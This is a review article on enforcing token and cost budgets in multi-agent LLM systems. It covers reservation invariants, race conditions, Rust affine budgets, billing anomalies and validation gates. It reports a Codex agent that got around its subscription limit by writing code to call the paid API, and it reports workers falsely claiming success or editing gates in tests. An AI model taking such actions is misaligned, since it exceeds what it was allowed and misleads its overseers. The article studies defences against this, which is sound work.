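The argument depends on every agent staying within its limit, which is much harder to ensure than keeping the sum of the limits within B. A harness can check the sum when it sets the limits, because all the numbers are available then. But the number of tokens a model call used is available only when the call returns. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract therefore cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the budget, and can only prevent later calls. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, sum up the gap as "Allocation safety is not execution safety". They focus mainly on lost messages and crashes, but the gap exists even without such failures.

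If the monitor allows a worker's next call whenever the worker has any tokens left, and no call uses more than m tokens, each worker can exceed its limit by almost m, and n workers together by almost n × m. In the example, the three workers' limits add up to 90,000 tokens, and the reserve of 10,000 covers the worst-case overshoot only if no call uses more than about 3,300. Later calls in a long session can be larger than that, because each prompt usually includes the conversation so far. The parent may also have spent the reserve on something else.

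Limits on the number of calls don't have this problem. Each call counts as one, so the harness can refuse any call that would exceed the limit. Ye and Tan rate enforcement as "full" for limits on iterations, external calls, duration and totals over several calls, and as approximate for costs. The rating is generous for duration, because the monitor checks the time before each action and a slow action can still run past the deadline. For token totals, "full" means only that the agent stops after crossing the threshold.

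A developer can turn a limit on the number of calls into a limit on tokens by also capping the size of each call. Ten calls of at most 8,000 tokens each, counting both input and output, can't use more than 80,000. This guarantee may be wasteful, since most calls will be smaller, but it doesn't depend on measuring usage afterward.

The harness can also reserve a call's estimated maximum cost beforehand and refuse the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared Ye and Tan's software with two other budget mechanisms on this basis and recorded no overshoot. In one test, the budget was about half a cent, too little for even one call, and the harness refused all 30 attempts. But version 0.3.2 of the software had raised an internal error in every trial, so Khan used its contract format and enforced the limit with other code. That result is therefore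 weak evidence of how well the software itself enforces budgets. Khan reports that with a budget of two cents, all three mechanisms allowed one call and refused the second.

### Zero violations and a 56,000-token agent

Ye and Tan tested the conservation rule on a chain of three agents (a researcher, an analyser and a reporter) that wrote reports on 50 topics. The agents' token limits could total at most 100,000, and the researcher could make no more than six web searches. They found "zero conservation violations" in all 50 trials.

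In one of those trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. This didn't count as a violation because the test applied the rule to the limits the agents received, not to the tokens they used. The software checks the sum of those limits before handing them out, so 50 trials without a violation show that the addition works, but not that total consumption always stayed within 100,000 tokens.

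Ye and Tan present the halted agent as evidence that enforcement works, and halting it did prevent further spending. But the agent had already gone 40% over its limit, which shows how late a check between actions can come. They don't report the total token use for that trial. If the other two agents had a combined limit of 60,000 tokens and used all of it, the chain would have consumed 116,000.

In the same experiment, several language models scored the quality of reports written with and without contracts. The scores varied much less with contracts (a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with 9.07 without), but most of this difference comes from one very poor report in the group without contracts. When that report is excluded, the variance without contracts is only 1.4 times the variance with them, and Ye and Tan put the probability of a real difference at 88.5%.

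### The code-review experiment

The main result comes from a different experiment, in which one agent wrote Python code and another tested it, then approved it or asked for a revision. Ye and Tan ran the pair twice on each of 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without, using models from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family.

| Average per problem | With contract | Without contract |
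|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Variance in tokens | 10.1 million | 5.29 billion |
| Rounds of revision | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. Agents with a contract had a limit of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and they received messages about how much of their budget they had used. Agents without one had no token limit or messages and could take up to six rounds. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of these differences reduced token use.

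The published variance shows that the token limit never stopped a run with a contract. If even one of those 70 runs had used 50,000 tokens, it alone would have pushed the variance above 30 million, three times the reported figure. The savings must therefore have come from the tighter limit on rounds and calls, from the messages, or from both.

The number of calls fell by half, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of five comes from each call using about 770 tokens instead of 3,850. The messages may have led the agents to write less. But late rounds also use the most tokens per call, because their prompts contain the earlier attempts, so cutting those rounds lowers the average. Two further groups, one with messages and six rounds and one with three rounds and no messages, would have separated these effects.

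The average also hides how much token use varied between runs. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean, which implies that a few runs used an extremely large number of tokens. The contract may have saved much less than 90% on a typical problem. Preventing the extreme runs is still valuable, and is arguably the purpose of a budget.

The agents with a contract solved 37 problems, and those without solved 42. Ye and Tan describe the difference as statistically insignificant (p = 0.13), but that p-value corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 16-point loss to a 2-point gain, so the contract may still have lowered the success rate. The agents with a contract used far fewer tokens per solved problem, about 6,500 compared with 57,700. Those without a contract used about 436,000 more tokens for each of their five additional solutions.

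### Two smaller experiments

In 24 crisis-communication scenarios, agents whose contracts set a quality threshold and a limit on iterations used 23% fewer tokens than agents without contracts (p = 0.005). The difference in quality was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). Ye and Tan therefore call the quality "statistically equivalent", but failing to find a significant difference in 24 scenarios isn't evidence that none exists. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while its counterpart with a contract finished the task.

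In the last experiment, a model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three contracts that allowed different amounts of reasoning and time. The final column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that runs that timed out counted as wrong.

| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Timed out | Correct | Correct among runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 s | 26% | 70% | 95% |
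| Economical | Low | 60 s | 14% | 76% | 88% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 s | 10% | 86% | 96% |

Ye and Tan interpret the rise from 70% to 86% (p ≈ 0.05) as a trade-off between resources and quality. The final column suggests that the time limit explains most of the rise. Runs that finished were about as accurate in urgent mode as in balanced mode, so a longer deadline without extra reasoning might have produced a similar rise. However, the runs that timed out may have involved harder puzzles, which extra reasoning could have helped solve.

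### The $47,000 bill

Ye and Tan open their paper with a story about a team that used four agents for market research. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. Ye and Tan later call the danger of unbounded loops the "$47K problem" and present the code-review result as an answer to it.

Their source is a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups, credited to Teja Kusireddy. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared in a Medium post, and that the Tech Startups version added details such as the four agents' roles. Another retelling, RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, identifies Kusireddy as the engineer it happened to. The accounts therefore seem to go back to one person.

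That person also had a commercial interest in the story. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the original account and attributes it to GetOnStack, a company developing a platform meant to prevent such failures. ZenML warns that the account is promotional and that nobody has independently verified its claims about the platform. None of the retellings adds an invoice or a statement from the model's provider.

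The figures don't add up either. The account gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, after which the team stopped the agents. These total $25,658, leaving more than $21,000 of the bill unexplained. The retellings also disagree about whether anyone was watching. In Data Party THU's condensed repost, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, the team says it "watched the bill climb", which is hard to reconcile with a loop that nobody noticed, though the repost may have garbled the original. Something like the incident may well have happened, but the $47,000 figure is one company's unsupported claim.

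The evidence for this type of failure is better than the evidence for this particular example. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and found loops without a reliable limit in 47 of them. The scan shows that runaway sessions are possible, but not that anyone has paid for one. Khan collected reports of actual overruns from public bug trackers, and the largest was about $2,150, less than a twentieth of the famous $47,000 bill. Companies may not report larger losses, so this doesn't rule out a bill that size.

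A long loop of cheap calls is the easiest kind of overrun for Ye and Tan's monitor to stop. If each call costs a few cents, a check between calls will end a session with a $5 limit within a few cents of $5. But simpler tools could also have stopped such a loop. Ye and Tan surveyed eight agent frameworks and found that all of them already offered an iteration limit and a timeout. One of the eight was LangGraph, from the makers of the LangChain software that the four agents reportedly used. As ZenML points out, existing tools and ordinary engineering practice could have prevented many of the problems in GetOnStack's account.

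## Budget overruns in practice and a budget that cannot be copied

Documented overruns are much smaller than $47,000, but there are many. In June 2026, Khan published a catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns from 21 projects for building or running agents, including LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Claude Code. Each case is based on a public bug report with a quotation from a user or maintainer. Khan also built a budget that a program cannot copy and tested what this adds to a simple counter.

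### How the cases were found and labelled

Khan started with agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their bug trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" and compiled a catalogue of 110 entries: the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

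Two people independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement doesn't directly support the number 63, because the two bug labels cover 82 entries and Khan arrived at 63 through a separate grouping.

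Agreement was much lower (κ = 0.44) when the raters sorted the entries into eight mechanisms, partly because many entries involve more than one. For example, an agent may keep retrying because the framework ignores the setting that limits retries. The counts for each mechanism are therefore rough.

The catalogue gives no estimate of how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for their budget problems and nobody counted the sessions that ended normally. Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects without selecting for budget problems and found possible cases in 12. This suggests that overruns also occur outside the original projects, but it doesn't give a rate per session. The reported dates are inconsistent too. Khan places the two main searches in summer and autumn 2025 and mentions four later additions, but 15 entries date from 2026.

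### How agents overspend

Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing call and the user pays for every attempt, are the largest group, with 27 entries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had such a loop in compaction, the step that summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. One user spent $235 in four days. The developers fixed the bug within two days of the report, but another report refers to at least ten similar bugs from August to December 2025.

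Another 13 entries involve prompts that grow too large. In the Mastra framework, a second model kept notes on the agent's work, and a single call to that model could reach 2 million tokens when the agent's tools produced a lot of output. A limit on the number of calls would not have prevented this.

The largest loss, about $2,150, makes up most of the catalogue's total. Khan found no case where a fix prevented an overrun before it cost any user money, but such cases would hardly appear in a collection of reported overruns.

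A later case shows how an agent can get around a limit. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes giving a large batch of images and videos to ten sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in July 2026. When one session reached the limit of the subscription it ran on, it wrote a program that used OpenAI's pay-per-use service instead, and the user's bill for one day was $453. The instructions had forbidden the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the paid service. This is one user's account, but any budget check has the same weakness, because it can cap only the spending that passes through it. Keeping the credentials for the paid service away from the agent would have been safer than adding another instruction.

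### Three agents and one balance

Eleven entries involve agents that delegate work to other agents. Khan reproduced one such fault with a parent agent that had a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The parent started three child agents, each of which made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call cost 23 units, but the program had estimated 31.

Before its call, each child checked that the recorded spending plus 31 was at most 60. After the call, it added the actual cost to the record. This works if the children take turns. The first spends 23. The second finds that 23 + 31 = 54 and goes ahead, which brings the total to 46. The third finds that 46 + 31 = 77 and stops.

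If the children run in parallel, the same program overspends.

| Step | Event | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child A finds that 0 + 31 is at most 60 and starts its call | 0 |
| 2 | Child B makes the same check and starts its call | 0 |
| 3 | Child C makes the same check and starts its call | 0 |
| 4 | A's call returns, and A records 23 | 23 |
| 5 | B's call returns, and B records 23 | 46 |
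| 6 | C's call returns, and C records 23 | 69 |

Each child calculated correctly, but from a balance that didn't yet include the other two calls. The shop's two sessions made the same mistake when they both refunded one €80 order.

The remedy is to reserve each call's estimated usage before making the call. A child locks the record, checks the balance, records its estimated 31 units as reserved and unlocks the record. When the call returns, the child replaces the 31 with the actual 23. If B checks while A's reservation is open, it finds that the two calls would need 31 + 31 = 62 units, which is too many, and doesn't make its call.

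Khan ran five versions of the program 30 times each.

| Version | Cap | Children that made a call | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, budget divided among children | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget divided among children | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

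The fair comparison is between the two Python versions. Each Rust child received 20 of the 60 units, less than the estimate of 31, so none did any work. With a cap of 100, using 69 units would have been within the budget even without a lock. The last version used only 1 unit per call because its prompt was shorter, so it could not have come near the cap either.

The 30 repetitions add little evidence because Khan used settings that made the runs nearly identical. But the race follows from the arithmetic, so one run is enough to demonstrate it.

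The locked Python version was also stricter than necessary. It spent 23 units, whereas children taking turns could have spent 46. If B had waited for A's call to finish, B's check would have given 23 + 31 = 54, and B could have gone ahead.

### Reserving the cost of a call

Before a call, the harness has the whole prompt and can set a maximum length for the reply, but the reply's actual length is still unknown. It therefore reserves the most that the call could cost:

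r = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) works through an example with invented prices. A support ticket has a budget of $0.02. The prompt has 1,200 tokens at up to $8 per million, and the reply can have up to 250 tokens at $20 per million, so the controller reserves $0.0146. The call actually costs $0.01. A second call would need another $0.0146 reserved, but only $0.01 is left, so the controller refuses it, even though a second call that cost the same as the first would have fitted the budget exactly.

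The cap holds because of an invariant. If B is the budget, then at every moment

money spent + money reserved ≤ B

The harness rejects any reservation that would break this invariant. When a call ends, its actual cost c replaces its reservation r. As long as c ≤ r, the sum on the left cannot rise, so the invariant holds after every call.

Khan instead states that all reservations in a session add up to at most B. That is wrong once unused units return to the budget, although the cap itself still holds. When the three children take turns, the first two reserve 62 units in total under a cap of 60 but spend only 46.

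The condition c ≤ r depends on four assumptions: the estimate of input tokens is not too low, the provider bills for no more output than the maximum, it reports at least as much usage as it bills for, and its prices do not change during the session. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. When it reported a fifth of the true cost, all of them did, by 138% on average. Comparing the records with the provider's actual bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%.

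Sometimes the harness cannot determine what a call cost, for instance because the connection timed out while the provider was still working. OpenAI's controller then keeps the reservation and permanently stops the run.

### The price of caution

A harness can estimate the number of input tokens in several ways. Khan's default method bases its estimate on the prompt's length in bytes. For Anthropic's models, it doubles that estimate because complicated tool descriptions can add tokens. The doubling is not excessive, since the true number was 1.88 times the undoubled estimate in the worst case Khan observed.

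| Method | Amount reserved, compared with actual cost | Extra delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes with a fixed margin (default) | 4 to 6 times | Negligible |
| Margin that adapts to earlier calls | 2.1 times (median) | Negligible |
| Exact token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Over 5,190 calls, the default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations must have raised the average.

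The harness releases the unused part of each reservation after the call, but large reservations still leave some of the budget unspent. Khan tried the default method in Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, with 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the harness refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but the reservation for the next one was larger than that. Parallel agents make this worse because they hold reservations at the same time.

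The harness may refuse every call if the budget is small enough, as in the half-cent test described earlier. With the same cap (540 units), it also refused the first call to Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent without a cap had finished a similar task for 358 units, although the figures come from separate series of tests and may not be fully comparable. A cruder estimate in Khan's Python simulation, however, was too low and let the agent spend 168% of its cap.

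### A budget that the compiler will not copy

Reservation with a lock prevents the race, but a program will still run if the programmer forgets the lock. Khan's other remedy is meant to prevent such a program from running.

Khan's budget relies on ownership, a feature of the programming language Rust. Each value has one owner, and when a program passes a value to a new owner, the previous owner can normally no longer use it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks this before the program runs. Computer scientists call a value affine if a program may use it at most once. Khan defines a budget as an affine value with operations to spend from it, split it, or merge it with another. Each operation uses up the old budget and returns a new one.

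```rust
let (parent, child) = budget.split(20)?;  // two budgets replace the old one
let copy = child.clone();                 // does not compile: no such method
budget.spend(5);                          // does not compile: already handed on
```

A program may discard a budget without spending it, which is safe because discarding it can only reduce spending. If the budget were a linear value, a stricter kind that must be used exactly once, an agent that finished under budget would need extra code to dispose of the remainder.

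Khan translated the unlocked Python program into Rust in three ways: giving the same budget to two children, copying it for each child, and using the parent's budget after dividing it. The compiler rejected all three. A programmer who makes one of these mistakes in Rust gets an error message before the program makes any calls, whereas in Python they may not discover it until they are billed.

The program checks the cap at runtime, not at compile time, using a subtraction that fails if the reservation is larger than the balance. The affine type ensures that no other agent can spend from a second copy of the balance. If the estimate is too low, the program still compiles and overspends.

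Code can still get around this protection by creating a new budget with more money, so Khan lets only an approved list of files create budgets. Code can also contact the provider directly without a budget, unless the program's only route to the provider is a function that requires one. The type works only within a single running program, so servers that share a budget need another mechanism.

Few existing agents could easily adopt the non-copyable budget type, because none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust and most of the incidents come from Python frameworks. Khan estimates that the type could have prevented at most about 12 of the 110 cases outright, those in which a framework had no working budget. In the Rig test, four parallel agents together spent $0.0400 of a $0.05 cap, but they drew on a shared pool that itself relies on a lock.

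For a single agent working step by step, the type doesn't improve the outcome, because no parallel agents are drawing on the same budget. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, as did Agent Contracts in the two-cent comparison described earlier.

In these tests, staying within budget depended on checking the cost before each call. With the same two-cent cap but a different Claude model, five other arrangements went over in all 30 runs. Three of them, the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't measure money. The other two were a cost monitor and LiteLLM's proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the provider. Both add up costs only after each call returns, so they allow the call that breaks the cap and block the next one. A team with a Python agent would therefore gain most from reserving money before each call, with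 a lock if several agents share the budget.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide this reasoning but bill for it as output. Khan puts its length at 5 to 50 times that of the visible answer. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because the caller's output limit supposedly doesn't cover the hidden reasoning. If that were so, the bill could exceed any reservation based on that limit.

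Providers' current documentation contradicts this. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most such work, states that `max_output_tokens` limits reasoning and visible text together. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes `max_tokens` for Claude models in the same way. In principle, then, a harness can bring reasoning models back under the cap by reserving the full maximum.

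Reserving enough money for the maximum output is expensive, however. If the model reaches the maximum while it is still reasoning, the customer pays and gets no answer, so OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. At $30 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the harness would have to reserve $0.75 for the output of each call, even if the answer is one sentence.

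Neither OpenAI's reasoning effort nor Anthropic's thinking budget is an enforced cap, though Khan also recommends both as such. OpenAI says that effort "guides" how much the model thinks. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the thinking budget a target, and according to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 reject such budgets. A newer option, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, covers all the calls an agent makes in response to one user message. The model sees a running count of the tokens it has left, so it can wrap up in time, but Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

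| Control | What it covers | Does the provider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output tokens (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Reasoning and answer in one call | Yes |
| Reasoning effort (OpenAI) | Amount of reasoning in one call | No |
| Thinking budget (older Claude models) | Reasoning in one call | No |
| Task budget (newer Claude models, in beta) | All calls in response to one user message | No |
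| Project spending limit (OpenAI) | All of a project's calls | Yes, but possibly with a delay |

The controls marked "No" are only guidance, which can fail badly. In *thinkingLevel*, a user of Google's Gemini reports a call in June 2026 that used 63,853 reasoning tokens at the level "low" and returned no answer. An enforced maximum would have limited the tokens used, but it applies to one call at a time. To cap a whole session, the harness still has to track token use across calls.

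Even an enforced maximum may not limit the bill. In July 2026, customers compared usage figures in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One had limited a call to GPT-5.6 Luna to 16,384 tokens. The model stopped after exactly that many reasoning tokens without producing an answer, but OpenAI's system reported 273,250 output tokens.

The customers worked out a probable cause. The reasoning came in 32 blocks of 512 tokens, and the system seems to have added the running total after each block instead of only that block's 512 tokens. That would give 512 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 270,336, within about 1% of the reported figure. Another customer showed that the bills for two sister models matched the inflated counts to a tenth of a cent. OpenAI's staff passed the reports in this thread to a specialist team, and a later message mentioned "some improvements", but nobody from OpenAI confirmed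 a billing error. In another thread, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a user reports paying $250 for a single call limited to 128,000 tokens, which should have cost about $2 at the same rate.

If the customers are right, the Luna call used nearly 17 times as much as a reservation based on the maximum would have set aside. OpenAI's controller, published the following month, stops a run when the reported output exceeds the maximum. It would have prevented a second such call but not the charge for the first.

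## Spending limits proved before a run or kept through failures

Reserving money before each call keeps an agent within its budget as long as the bills match the estimates. But a company can't use this method to work out how much a planned group of agents could spend in total, and the method depends on the record of reservations surviving a crash. Two papers from 2026 calculate spending limits before the run, and a third from that year keeps budgets intact when machines fail. A fourth paper uses reservations to limit possible harm instead of spending.

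### Adding up a whole tree of budgets

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system that examines the program it has to change and then chooses an arrangement of agents. Because the arrangement differs from task to task, the system checks the arrangement's budgets each time, before any agent calls a model.

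Each agent has a budget with six entries: iterations of its loop, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. For every agent A that delegates work, the check requires

c_A + the sum of its children's budgets ≤ B_A

in all six entries, where B_A is A's budget and c_A is what A spends on its own work. This is the conservation rule with the parent's own spending included. The paper's example has an orchestrator, which hands out the work, and three children.

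| | Iterations | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Tester | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Total for the children | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |
| Left for the orchestrator | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

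The paper presents this tree as valid, but it passes only if the orchestrator runs no iterations itself. Even one would bring the total to 31, one more than its budget allows. The paper's diagram leaves c_A out of the rule. Without that term, the agents on each level could together spend the whole root budget, so a three-level tree could spend three times that amount.

The proof starts with the agents that have no children, each of which a tracker keeps within its own budget. If each child of a parent A, together with everything below it, stays within the child's budget, then A and everything below it spend at most c_A plus the sum of the children's budgets. The check has already shown that this total is no more than B_A. Repeating this argument up to the root shows that the whole tree stays within the root's budget. The check visits each agent and each link between agents once, so it remains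 fast for large trees.

The theorem rests on four conditions:

- Every tool call has a fixed cost in all six entries.
- Every search of the code stops at a fixed depth, so no agent's run goes on forever.
- At each step, an agent chooses from a finite number of actions.
- The tracker keeps each agent's own spending within its budget.

Talluri and colleagues say their software meets the last condition, but their published algorithm doesn't guarantee it. Like Ye and Tan's monitor, the tracker lets an agent start another iteration whenever it has any budget left, so the final iteration can exceed the limit. The tracker also checks a parent's spending against its full budget, although the parent may spend only what remains after its children's budgets are subtracted. A harness could fix both problems by reserving the maximum each call could use and giving each parent a separate allowance for its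 own work.

The first condition also fails for model calls, because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a reply will use, so the theorem bounds only average spending. Talluri and colleagues sketch a formula for the probability of a large overrun, using a maximum of 6,000 tokens per step. For the coder in the table, with its five iterations, the formula guarantees only that the chance of using twice the budget is below 33%.

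Talluri and colleagues present their check as the first to run before any model call, but Ye and Tan's software already adds up limits before handing them out. The new part is checking the whole planned tree at once. If an agent creates a helper that the plan didn't include, the harness has to check again. Talluri and colleagues' evidence is mainly their proof, but they also ran five multi-agent jobs in a simplified test environment. All five stayed within budget, but they used about 6,000 tokens on average, less than the smallest preset allows a single agent, so they didn't test what happens near a limit.

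### A limit on attempts that allows for repairs

In Talluri and colleagues' system, retries draw on the parent's existing budget. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), from the same team as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, allows a failed job to restart with fresh attempts and still calculates a limit beforehand.

Their basic unit consists of a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker is an agent that attempts the task, and the gate is a validator that decides whether the result passes. If the gate rejects the result, the worker tries again, up to a maximum of m attempts. Several such loops can form a graph in which later loops wait for earlier ones. When a loop runs out of attempts, the harness can send the work back to an earlier loop. That loop and everything after it then start again with their full number of attempts. If the harness allows R such repairs, the total number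 of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × (m₁ + … + m_n)

Three loops limited to 4, 3 and 3 attempts, with two repairs allowed, can therefore make at most 3 × 10 = 30 attempts. All these numbers are in a configuration file, so an operator can work out the limit before authorizing the run.

A repair can increase the number of attempts left, so the proof that the run ends tracks both the repairs left and the attempts left. In this example, the pair starts at (2, 10). An attempt lowers the second number, giving (2, 9). A repair can raise the second number back to 10, but it lowers the first, giving at most (1, 10). Every step makes the pair smaller when pairs are compared by repairs first and attempts second. A pair of non-negative whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever in this order, so the run must end. The proof assumes that each attempt and each gate check ends, and it excludes time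 spent waiting for human approval.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that a single repair count must cover the whole graph, since two loops with their own counts could keep repairing each other. That would happen only if a repair also refilled those counts, because otherwise they would run out too. The harness reads the count from its permanent log, so a crash doesn't reset it. When the researchers removed this safeguard, the test for it ran without end instead of failing.

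With a limit on attempts, the formula gives a maximum price only if something also caps the cost of each attempt, because one attempt can be a whole agent session with many model calls. The paper proves a cap on the time each attempt takes. Suppose the configuration file allows 960 seconds and sets aside 60 of them for a handoff note. The harness stops the work after 900 seconds, and the worker gets at most 960 seconds in total. The harness never cuts off the gate, because an unfinished check gives no verdict, so the run can last for 960 seconds plus the gate's own time limit. In the released software, that limit is as long as the worker's, so the run can last up to 1,920 seconds. The file can also set a token limit, but the paper has no comparable proof for tokens.

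In an earlier version of the software, all 69 of the project's example loops declared a time limit, but the harness checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt. Fixing this revealed that most of the limits were too short. 65 of the loops allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask of every declared limit which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it, a habit other developers could easily adopt.

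### Completion without the worker's word

A worker's report that it has finished has no effect in this system, because the gate reads the files the worker produced and not its messages. The worker may not change the files that hold the gate's code and reference data. The harness checks those files after every attempt and stops the run if they have changed. Every verdict goes into a log whose entries are linked by digital fingerprints, so later edits can be detected. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove from the program's control flow that it can report a graph as done only if the log contains a passing verdict for every loop.

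The gate proved useful when a configuration mistake led one agent to save its work in its own directory. The agent reported "Created and verified", but the gate found nothing new in the shared workspace and rejected the result four times, after which the loop stopped. In deliberate tests, tasks were also never marked as done when workers falsely claimed success or edited the gate.

The theorem guarantees that a passing verdict exists, but that helps little if the gate is wrong. The researchers found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. One gate, meant to check that a company's accounts were in order, required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the easiest way to pass was to delete all the transactions. ToolGate's video search had the same weakness when it accepted an empty list.

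### Measuring the gate's own errors

To measure how often the gates erred, the researchers altered results that the gates had accepted. Some edits ruined the result, for example by emptying a file, and others left it valid, so the type of edit determined the correct verdict before any gate ran. Five AI agents also wrote 38 subtler edits that met the stated requirement literally but defeated its purpose. These agents saw what each loop was for but not its gate's code.

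| Edits | Bad results accepted | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original edits, after the gates were repaired | 0 of 209 | 0 of 62 |
| New type of edit, with the same repaired gates | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 35 |

The zeros in the top row are weak evidence of the gates' quality, because the researchers had used the same edits to find and fix the defects. They therefore left the gates unchanged and tried a new type of edit, which keeps a document's structure but removes its content. One gate accepted a data processing agreement that had all the required headings and no text under them. The original edits had not exposed this fault because they removed the headings along with the text.

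The 23% has a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 35%, and it may be too low. The gates originally accepted 21 of 67 supposedly ruined results, but the researchers reviewed those 21 and excluded seven that turned out to be valid. In one, the requirement was that tests contain no fixed delays, and the edit had removed the delays along with everything else. The researchers don't report reviewing the 46 results that the gates rejected. If some of those were valid too, the gates made false rejections that the table doesn't show, and they accepted more than 23% of the truly bad results. The edits were also artificial, so neither rate predicts how much bad work from real agents would get through.

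Where ordinary code can't determine whether a result is acceptable, the harness allows a model judge, but only alongside a deterministic gate, and both must accept the result. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding the judge cannot increase the share of bad results that pass a single check. With retries, however, a judge that mostly blocks good results can increase the share of accepted results that are bad. In the earlier retry example, 2.6% of accepted results were bad. A judge that blocked half the good results and none of the bad ones would raise that to 5%.

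The evidence for *Bounded Loops* consists of proofs, tests with scripted workers and a few runs with live agents. In nine tests with a scripted worker, the number of attempts matched the prediction exactly, and the two largest jobs stopped at the limit of ten. Four agents from different providers each did four small tasks, and all 16 runs passed on the first attempt, so they didn't test retries or repairs.

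### Budgets on machines that fail

These proofs assume that the harness has a complete record of what each agent has spent. Zhu and Wang consider what happens when a machine crash or a lost message leaves that record incomplete. In their example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments in total and gives workers A and B permission to make one each.

| Step | Event | Payments completed |
|---|---|---|
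| 1 | B makes its payment | 1 |
| 2 | A requests its payment, but the reply gets lost | 1 |
| 3 | A's controller stops waiting and returns A's unit to the coordinator | 1 |
| 4 | B receives the returned unit and spends it | 2 |
| 5 | A's original payment goes through | 3 |

A longer wait would not solve the problem, because the controller can't distinguish a failed request from a slow one. Repeated messages can cause a similar fault. If a worker receives the same one-unit transfer twice and counts both copies, the budget grows by a unit that nobody issued.

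Zhu and Wang's remedy is a record that gives every unit of budget exactly one owner and one status. A unit can be available, in transit, reserved, quarantined, spent or written off, and the six totals must always add up to the amount issued. A unit is quarantined when a request may have gone out and its outcome is unknown. In the example, step 2 leaves one unit spent and one quarantined. No unit is available for B's second payment, so the system refuses it.

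Moving a unit of budget between two machines takes several steps, since one can crash while the other keeps running. The sender first marks the unit as in transit, so neither machine can spend it. A shared record then changes once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". If the transfer message arrives again, the receiver finds the decision already made and adds nothing. A machine that restarts after a crash reads the same record. When two branches pass their budgets to a shared agent, the system combines them only if they have no unit in common.

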